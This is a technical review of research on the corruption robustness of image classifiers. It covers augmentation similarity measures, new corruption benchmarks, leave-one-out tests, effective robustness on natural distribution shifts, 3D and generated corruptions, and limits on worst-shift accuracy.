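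In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that AugMix cut average error on the standard benchmarks, from 27.0% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 58.1% to 49.2% on ImageNet-C. The improvement seems to come from the later layers of the network. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of successive layers of a ResNet-50. AugMix narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in deep layers but hardly changed it in shallow ones.

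### Measuring how similar two operations are

Averaging shifted copies of a picture gives a ghosted image that looks a lot like motion blur. To test whether this resemblance matters, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on overlaid copies altered by one type of operation at a time, never including motion blur itself. The geometric operations greatly reduced errors on motion blur, while the colour operations did not help. Excluding a test corruption from training by name therefore does not ensure that it is new to the network.

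To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represent each operation by its average effect on a network with ordinary training. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the values in the network's last hidden layer for a picture $x$. An operation $t$ then has the features

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Two operations are similar if their features are close together, even if they change individual pixels in different ways.

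An augmentation method produces many different operations, so there is also the question of which of them to compare with the corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the closest one. For a random sample $\mathbb{A}$ of operations from the method $p_a$, and a corruption with distribution $p_c$, the Minimal Sample Distance is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}}\ \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|.$$

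A small experiment shows why the minimum distance was chosen over the average. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noise in the training mixture fell, the average distance from the test corruption grew steadily, but a few similar examples were enough to keep error low until almost no noise was left.

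They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between Minimal Sample Distance and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean identical rankings). It was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur, 0.68 for fog and 0.66 for contrast. The measure worked poorly for the other three, which were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

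These correlations alone don't separate the effect of resemblance from that of variety. A subset with more operations is more likely to include something close to any given corruption, but its variety might also help for other reasons. Individual operations, however, had specific effects. Including sideways shifts brought the training images closer to motion blur and lowered errors on it. Solarize did the same for impulse noise, which also adds bright pixels. Neither operation brought the training images noticeably closer to the other corruption.

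In a further experiment, Mintun and colleagues varied the resemblance to the test corruptions while keeping the method the same. They drew 100,000 AugMix operations, sorted them by distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and trained networks on small fixed subsets. About 1,000 random operations worked as well as full AugMix, which normally generates about 5 million. About 100 of the closest operations did slightly better than full AugMix, while the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The most similar operations therefore matter a great deal but need not be frequent, so a broad mixture can prepare a network for many corruptions at once.

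### Test corruptions unlike the standard ones

If AugMix does well because it resembles the benchmark, it should do worse on corruptions it doesn't resemble. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that cover parts of the picture. They kept the ten that were furthest from the existing benchmark in their feature space and adjusted the severities so that a normally trained network made about as many errors as on the old set. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The new test sets are CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ and ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ (pronounced "C-bar").

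The table shows how many percentage points each method lowered the average error by, compared with ordinary training. Stylized-ImageNet is a set of training pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 15.9 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 10.0 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
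| Adversarial noise training | – | – | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | – | – | 5.7 | 1.9 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions, but AutoAugment and AugMix kept 60 to 80% of their gains. Augmenting with patches of noise kept a third of its gain on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on ImageNet. It does as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but worse on the new corruptions.

The gains on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ are also uneven. AugMix cut errors on "blue noise sample" from 68.6% to 43.2%, but left errors on "inverse sparkles" at about 76%. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure failed to capture a similarity between blue noise sample, which adds dark pixels, and impulse noise. AutoAugment's gain on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ came almost entirely from blue noise sample and a checkerboard pattern. Without these two corruptions, the average error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment,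 57.2% for patches of noise and 54.3% for AugMix.

Resemblance may not account for the whole shortfall. Mintun and colleagues point out that Stylized-ImageNet looks unlike any of the test corruptions, yet it lost most of its advantage too. Their explanation is that it mainly helps with high-frequency damage, which is less common in the $\bar{C}$ set. Yang and colleagues' study of training dynamics offers similar evidence. One of their methods simply stops updating the first layers early in training. On 100 ImageNet classes, it lowered the mCE of a MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, by 3.0 points on the standard corruptions but by only 0.5 on the $\bar{C}$ set. The method adds no new kinds of altered pictures that could resemble the standard corruptions, so some of the shortfall in the table may also come from the choice of new corruptions.

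In *Suppress and Diversify*, the same group (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on a wider range of networks. The method compares how each filter in the first layers responds to clean and corrupted copies of a picture. Early in training, it keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the stable ones. The table gives mCE before and after adding the method.

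| Network or training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ConvNeXt, modern training recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |
| ViT-Tiny, 100 classes | 76.2 → 76.1 | 72.7 → 70.5 |

Gains are often smaller on the new set, $\bar{C}$, than on the standard one, but not always. AugMix clearly improved results on the standard set and slightly worsened them on $\bar{C}$. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, improved equally on both, and a small vision transformer improved only on $\bar{C}$.

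Yang and colleagues also tested real driving scenes, where the task is to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100. Averaged over six networks, their method raised the score by 1.4 points in fog, 1.4 at night and 1.1 in snow, and lowered it by 0.4 in rain. Results for individual networks varied much more, and one network gained 5.2 points at night but lost 5.4 in rain.

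### Leaving one corruption out

A more direct test of general robustness is to train a network on every corruption except one and then evaluate it on the one left out. The results of two such tests seem to contradict each other.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, took a small convolutional network trained on clean handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 30 of 31 corruptions at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, while fine-tuning on all 31 gave 98.0%.

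Accuracy on some corruptions changed much more than the average did. Among the 15 corruptions that Mu and Gilmer chose for the final benchmark, accuracy rose from 56% to 87% on shifted digits and from 92% to 97% on fog. But it fell from 91% to 75% on digits with a vertical stripe of inverted pixels, and from 96% to 85% on rescaled digits. Excluding shifted digits, average accuracy fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%.

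Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10-C, training and testing at the same severity, and got much better results. They could apply only 13 of the 15 corruptions to the training images, so motion blur and snow are missing. The last column is the share of the ordinary network's errors that the training removed.

| Omitted corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on the others | Errors removed |
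|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% | 80% |
| Speckle noise | 70% | 94% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 94% | 80% |
| Zoom blur | 80% | 94% | 70% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 95% | 67% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 85% | 65% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 94% | 76% |
| Contrast | 82% | 90% | 45% |
| Elastic distortion | 86% | 92% | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 88% | 40% |
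| Fog | 90% | 91% | 6% |
| Brightness | 95% | 94% | −17% |

Average accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. But leaving out one corruption is a weak test if training still includes a near-duplicate. For example, a network that has not trained on shot noise has still trained on speckle noise, which is nearly the same.

### Do near-duplicates explain the gains?

The overlap score from *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* offers a way to check. Let $R_c(f) = A_c(f)/A_{\text{clean}}(f)$ be the accuracy of a network $f$ on corruption $c$ relative to its clean accuracy. Let $f_0$ be a network with ordinary training, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the same network with corruption 1 or corruption 2 added to half of each training batch. The overlap is

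$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2(f_1) - R_2(f_0)}{R_2(f_2) - R_2(f_0)} + \frac{R_1(f_2) - R_1(f_0)}{R_1(f_1) - R_1(f_0)}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the tested corruption. For example, if training on noise gives half the gain on blur that training on blur does, and training on blur gives a fifth of the gain on noise that training on noise does, the overlap is $(0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$.

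On 100 ImageNet classes, the three kinds of noise, the four blurs and pixelation overlapped most with the rest of ImageNet-C. If near-duplicates explain the CIFAR-10-C results, training on the other corruptions should also help most with these, and it did. The first eight rows of the table belong to this group if speckle noise and Gaussian blur are counted with the other noises and blurs. Training on the other corruptions removed 75% of the errors on these eight and 33% of the errors on the remaining five. These are shares of the original errors, so the difference is not only due to room for improvement.

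The 90% on contrast also looks less like robustness to something new because Yin and colleagues had trained the network on brightness changes and fog before testing it on low contrast. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlap scores, and one category covers changes in lighting, including contrast and brightness. Across the 21 networks they tested on all 40 corruptions, robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. The 91% on fog is one percentage point above the 90% from ordinary training.

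But near-duplicates don't fully explain why results on the digits were so much worse, because Mu and Gilmer's training set contained them too. When they left out motion blur, for example, defocus, zoom and Gaussian blur remained, but the training removed only about 16% of the errors. When they left out zigzag lines drawn over the digit, straight and dotted lines remained, and the training removed about half. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that their all-but-one networks failed on an omitted noise even with another noise in training. The small network and the many changes of shape and position among the 31 corruptions may have contributed to the poor results on digits. A stricter test on CIFAR-10-C would leave out a whole category at a time.

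The overlap score also helps find corruptions that a benchmark doesn't cover. The paper that introduced it describes two that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a square inside it. Augmentation helped less as its resemblance to the test corruptions decreased. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix lowered errors (relative to AlexNet's, as in mCE) by 15 points on the eight high-overlap corruptions in ImageNet-C and by 8 on the other seven. It lowered them by 3 on border and didn't lower them on obstruction. Adversarial noise training, a narrower method, lowered errors by 21 and 5 points on the two parts of ImageNet-C, but raised them by 5 on border and 8 on obstruction.

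Testing one new corruption from each family does not avoid the problem. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained "teacher" networks on the 15 main corruptions and tried to pass their robustness to "student" networks trained only on clean pictures from a harder dataset. They penalised a student if one of its layers grouped pictures differently from a layer of the teacher. They tested on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, one from each family.

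With a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures combined rose from 52.0% to 57.4%, though its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.0% to 73.9%. Averaged over three types of network, the method closed about a third of the gap to a student trained directly on corrupted pictures. In all four families it did better than making the student copy the teacher's internal values. Impressively, the student gained robustness without seeing any corrupted pictures, but the teacher had trained on shot noise and defocus blur, so speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of the four extra corruptions, were hardly new to it. Mintun and colleagues had warned that the four extra corruptions are too similar to the main fifteen to serve as an independent check.

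### Training on pictures from the web

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images may also score well on ImageNet-C because they saw similar corruptions in training. Li and colleagues found such corruptions in LAION, a dataset of web images.

One early result suggests that the robustness is broader than that. Mintun and colleagues tested a large convolutional network pretrained on a huge number of web photographs, with hashtags as labels. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, compared with about 58% on both for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its advantage over the ResNet-50 was almost as large on the dissimilar corruptions (18.5 points) as on the standard ones (20.0). Some of this advantage probably comes from the network's greater size, and the web photographs may also include pictures that resemble the dissimilar corruptions.

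To test whether a model's accuracy depends on training pictures that resemble the test pictures, one can remove those training pictures and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this for CLIP with test sets of sketches, artistic renditions and photographs, but not with blur, noise or contrast changes. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine similarity of their features in another CLIP model.

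CLIP correctly labelled 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those without a similar picture. This gap at first suggested that familiarity matters a lot, but it could also arise because common kinds of sketch are easier to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore changed the training data. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and removed every picture from LAION that was even more similar. CLIP's remaining training data was then no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is.

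For sketches, this meant removing 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, which lowered CLIP's accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%, based on its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The highly similar pictures therefore account for only about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead. On artistic renditions, removing similar pictures lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

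This is good evidence that CLIP does more than recall near-copies of the test pictures, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues note, removing pictures close to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals in the training data. For blur, this would be like removing blurred dogs but keeping blurred cats, which is an easier test than any of the leave-one-out tests. A test of robustness to unseen blur would have to remove all the blurred pictures.

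## From synthetic corruptions to shifts in real photographs

Collecting and labelling photographs from other cameras, countries or years takes a lot of work. Corrupting existing images synthetically takes less, but the corrupted images are a good substitute only if models that stay accurate on them also stay accurate on the photographs.

Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Besides corruptions and adversarial attacks, they used natural shifts, which are test sets of unmodified pictures. These included ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set collected to reproduce the first; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which contain video frames.

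### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted photographs too. A new training method can therefore raise accuracy on a shifted test set just by making the model better in general. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, using only the 78 models without robustness training or extra data. A model's effective robustness is its distance above this line:

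$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the prediction. The relationship is straightest on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the fitted line is

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = k\,\text{logit}(x) + m, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

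with separate values of $k$ and $m$ for each shift. On ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00).

Suppose model A scores 80% on clean pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both sets. But if the line predicts shifted accuracies of 68% for A and 81% for B based on their clean accuracies, then A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −5.

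Real differences on ImageNetV2 are much smaller. EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, has a clean accuracy of 88.3%. The line predicts that its accuracy will fall by 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but it falls by 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

A model can also lie well above the line and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes (the same difference as transfer). One of their tests counts a video frame as wrong if the model mislabels any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. On the ImageNet-Vid version, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50, because they had lost so much accuracy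 on clean pictures.

### How well corruptions predict natural shifts

Taori and colleagues then asked whether models with high effective robustness on corruptions also have it on natural shifts. The table shows correlations between the two across the models that had robustness training or extra data. The last column covers the test with neighbouring frames.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid | YTBB | Neighbouring frames (ImageNet-Vid) |
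|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Brightness | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.61 |
| Fog | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.59 |

For ImageNetV2, a correlation of 0.25 means that corruption robustness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. For ObjectNet, it accounts for almost none. Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness is at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. This fits the new test sets but is too strong for the video frames, where the correlations are moderate, possibly because videos often contain motion blur and compression damage.

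The negative correlations for contrast and fog probably come from the adversarially trained models, which do well on neighbouring frames but badly on these two corruptions. The trade-off between noise and low-frequency corruptions therefore appears in real footage too.

These correlations don't show that training on a corruption would help. Taori and colleagues trained networks on brightness changes or blur and found no substantial effective robustness on the new test sets, although training on JPEG compression raised accuracy on the YTBB frames by 6.3 points. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged, so the number of pictures alone doesn't explain the benefit.

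### Renditions, blurry photographs and other places

In the main reply, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected four new test sets and found that augmentation designed for synthetic corruptions helped on two of them.

- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- **Real Blurry Images** has 1,000 photographs from Flickr that turned up in searches for a class name plus the word "blurry".
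- **StreetView StoreFronts** has pictures of shops and other businesses. The training pictures come from North America in 2019, and the test sets change the camera, the year or the country.
- **DeepFashion Remixed** has pictures of clothing, with test sets that change the size, viewpoint, zoom or amount of the garment that is hidden.

Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, an augmentation method that passes each training picture through a network that outputs pictures, such as one for compression or sharpening. The method randomly alters the network during this pass, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with strange distortions of colour and texture. The classifier trains on both the distorted pictures and the originals.

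The table shows error rates in percent for ResNet-50s. The synthetic blur figure is the average over the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | AugMix | DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 200 classes | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| Synthetic blur | 65 | 62 | 54 | 55 | 45 |
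| Real blur | 58.7 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| Storefronts, North America | 27.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 30.5 | – |
| Storefronts, France | 56.7 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 59.1 | – |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points without improving clean accuracy, so the gain is in robustness rather than general accuracy. Training with speckle noise, random noise that grows with a pixel's brightness, helped much less.

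The blur results are the closest test of whether a synthetic corruption can substitute for a real one. The training methods rank in a similar order on both kinds of blur, but the gains are much smaller on real blur, where the combined method lowered the error by 7 points, compared with 20 on synthetic blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 7-point gain is unlikely to be chance, but the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise could be. Synthetic blur is a reasonable guide to which methods help, but it exaggerates how much they help. Part of the gap may come from other differences between Flickr and ImageNet pictures, which are hard to separate from the effect of blur because the blurry photographs have no sharp originals.

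On storefronts, every method had about twice the error in France as in North America. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French buildings and shop designs look different in ways that texture distortions don't imitate. Changing the camera or the year hardly affected any method's error, so those tests left little to improve. On clothing, AugMix raised the score on the shifted sets from 55.1 to 57.3 (out of 100), but it also raised the unshifted score from 77.6 to 80.4, so the gap did not shrink. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested consistently improves robustness.

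### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks and ImageNet-R to a later version of their study and confirmed the gain. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2 it was 0.1 points below the line, compared with 0.8 below for an ordinary ResNet-50, and it had no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. Results from the same network can therefore support either study's conclusion, depending on the test set.

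The shifts also differ in what they change. Renditions and blurry photographs alter textures and fine detail, as many corruptions do. ImageNetV2 was meant to reproduce the original test set, so there is no obvious reason why training on distorted pictures should help with it. The shift may also be small. Networks lose 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for a bias in how its makers selected the pictures.

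Researchers disagree about how far to generalise. Hendrycks and colleagues see their results on renditions and real blur as strong support for synthetic benchmarks. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and robustness to ImageNet-R across all the models with robustness training or extra data. The correlation was 0.76 among models trained with methods such as augmentation, excluding those with adversarial training or extra data. Synthetic benchmarks thus seem useful for comparing augmentation methods on shifts in texture and image quality, but the evidence gives little reason to trust them for new places, viewpoints or selections of pictures.

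Recent results are just as mixed. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts CLIP while it classifies unlabelled test images. The method did well on synthetic corruptions and also beat the best competing method on four natural shifts, by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.1 on ImageNet-R. But in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), three training methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, though two of them had only one training run each.

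The more accurate model can also differ from one natural shift to another. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares a standard ConvNeXt with a version built to handle rotated pictures consistently. The modified network was 15.3 points more accurate on dog photographs from another country and 2.3 points more accurate on tissue scans from new hospitals. On ImageNetV2, a pretrained standard ConvNeXt was ahead by 4.5 points.

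### Corruptions that take depth into account

One reason synthetic corruptions differ from real ones is that they ignore distance. ImageNet-C blurs a nearby chair and the wall behind it equally, while a real lens can focus on only one of them. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or the 3D shape of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

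$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R$ is the clean picture, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object at pixel $x$, and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. With $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, 61% of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through, but only 5% from an object at 30 metres. The fog thus lowers contrast much more in the background than in the foreground.

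Kar and colleagues mainly tested networks that estimate which way each surface in a scene faces. Training on ordinary 2D corruptions lowered the error by 10% on 2D corruptions but by only 3% on 3D corruptions. Adding 3D blur and lighting changes to the training increased these reductions to 17% and 12%.

They also used commercial image-editing software to make photorealistic pictures with a shifted focus. Training on 2D corruptions lowered the error on these by 17%, probably because the training included plain defocus blur, and adding the 3D changes raised the improvement to 37%. Training on a crude imitation of blur can therefore help with more realistic blur, but a closer imitation works better. On ordinary photographs without added corruption, the 3D training led to slightly higher error than no corruption training.

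In image classification, DeepAugment combined with AugMix also helped much more on 2D corruptions than on 3D ones. But the 3D corruptions are still synthetic, so accuracy on them can't establish how well a network would do in real fog.

### Real weather and real cameras

The most direct comparison for real weather uses driving scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained to label every pixel in clear street scenes. The test images were synthetic corruptions of such scenes and real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, the average score on synthetic corruptions correlated with the score on real conditions at 0.76.

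The individual corruptions did not all match their real counterparts.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in on average. But they compared raw scores, so part of the 0.76 may reflect better networks scoring higher on all the test sets, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed with their fitted line.

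Cameras also cause distribution shifts. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. These settings combine several corruptions. For example, high sensitivity brightens the picture and adds noise.

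Baek and colleagues found that existing digital augmentations do not cover these shifts. Adding real camera variations to the training pictures made networks more robust to the camera shifts and to ImageNet-C, so robustness learned from real variation can also transfer to synthetic corruptions. Some of the photographs were so dark or overexposed that they lacked the information needed to recognise the object. For these, choosing better camera settings can help more than any training method.

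### Robustness after training for another task

Developers often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a different task. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested whether the adapted network keeps its robustness. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s with robustness training, and Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size without robustness training.

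In the first experiment, they froze the pretrained network and trained only new final layers to label every pixel. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each network lost under corruption.

| Pretrained network | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise training | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
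| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

Robustness carried over to the new task, with much the same limits as in classification. Adversarial noise training greatly reduced the loss on noise, helped somewhat with blur and did nothing for weather. The more varied augmentation helped with all four families.

In practice, developers usually retrain the whole network. Yamada and Otani did this too, and both robust ResNet-50s still did better than the ordinary one at labelling pixels and detecting objects. Swin-T did best on both tasks, although it was less robust on ImageNet-C than the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Yamada and Otani suggest that retraining can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because Swin-T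 and ResNet-50 also differ in their usual training recipes.

After retraining to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the networks. A robust network may therefore need robustness training again for a new task.

### Generated pictures with adjustable shifts

Image generators offer a compromise between easily controlled corruptions and realistic photographs. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) contains about 192,000 generated images of 100 ImageNet classes, covering 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are bad weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and dust.

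For each combination of class and shift, they trained a small set of extra weights $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ and added it to the generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

Increasing $s$ gradually adds snow, for example, while the object keeps roughly the same shape. A filter then removes pictures that no longer show the right object. Dünkel and colleagues can find each picture's failure point, the smallest $s$ at which a classifier mislabels it.

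They tested more than 40 classifiers. The scores below are for networks of comparable size and measure how much accuracy each loses relative to AlexNet, averaged over all shifts and strengths, so lower is better.

| Network | Average loss relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| VMamba | 0.57 |
| DeiT3 (vision transformer, modern training) | 0.61 |
| ConvNeXt (modern convolutional network) | 0.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.79 |
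| ViT (vision transformer, older training) | 0.93 |

This ranking does not hold for every shift. In the painting style, the older ViT lost less accuracy than the others when the shift was mild but more when it was strong, so the network that does best at one strength may not do best across several. In the cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every strength. Errors rose gradually as snow increased, but many networks failed suddenly at a moderate strength of the cartoon style, perhaps because they began predicting the ImageNet class "comic book".

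Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather with real photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained on ten kinds of object. Accuracy stayed near 95% under mild generated weather and fell under stronger weather, most of all in fog, but it remained higher than on real photographs of bad weather. They attribute this gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as noise, image size and image quality. The generator may also change more than the weather as $s$ increases.

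## Why worst-shift accuracy lags behind the average

Most training methods help much more with some shifts than with others. A gain on any shift raises the average, but worst-shift accuracy rises only if the model improves on the shift it handles worst, and it falls if accuracy on any shift drops below the old minimum. A method can therefore improve accuracy on most shifts and still lower worst-shift accuracy.

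### A limit on the minimum

Suppose developers take a model $f_0$ and add training on one family of corruptions, such as noise, to get the model $f_t$. Let $U$ be the set of test corruptions outside that family. The minimum over all corruptions can't be higher than the minimum over some of them, so

$$A_{\text{worst}}(f_t) \;\le\; \min_{c \in U} A_c(f_t) \;=\; \min_{c \in U}\big[A_c(f_0) + T_{t \to c}\big],$$

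where $T_{t \to c}$ is the transfer to corruption $c$. Without transfer, the limit is the lowest accuracy that the original model had outside the treated family. Even perfect accuracy on noise would not lift the minimum above it.

Average accuracy can rise without any improvement on the worst shift. If training raises accuracy by 30 points on each of three noise corruptions and changes nothing else, the average over fifteen corruptions rises by $3 \times 30 / 15 = 6$ points. If the worst shift is a blur, worst-shift accuracy does not change.

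If a method targets the family of corruptions that includes the worst shift, worst-shift accuracy can rise, but only to the lowest accuracy among the corruptions it does not target. To raise it further, the method has to improve every shift with accuracy near the minimum. Negative transfer makes this harder, because a large enough loss on a single shift lowers worst-shift accuracy.

### A guarantee for unknown mixtures

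The minimum also has a practical meaning. Suppose a share $w_c$ of the pictures in use has corruption $c$, with the shares adding up to 1. The model's accuracy on this mixture is

$$\sum_{c} w_c\, A_c(f) \;\ge\; A_{\text{worst}}(f)\sum_c w_c \;=\; A_{\text{worst}}(f).$$

Accuracy on a mixture of the tested shifts is lowest when every picture has the worst corruption, and it then equals worst-shift accuracy. Worst-shift accuracy is therefore the highest accuracy that developers can promise without knowing the mixture. Average accuracy is the accuracy on a mixture with equal shares of each shift.

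This guarantee covers only the tested shifts, and only one shift per picture. A picture with both fog and sensor noise may be harder than one with either alone. The guarantee also depends on the severities occurring in the same proportions as in the test. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Yin and colleagues averaged 90% on fog but scored only 74% at the harshest severity. To also cover every mixture of severities, developers need the stricter measure, the minimum accuracy over all pairs of corruption and severity.

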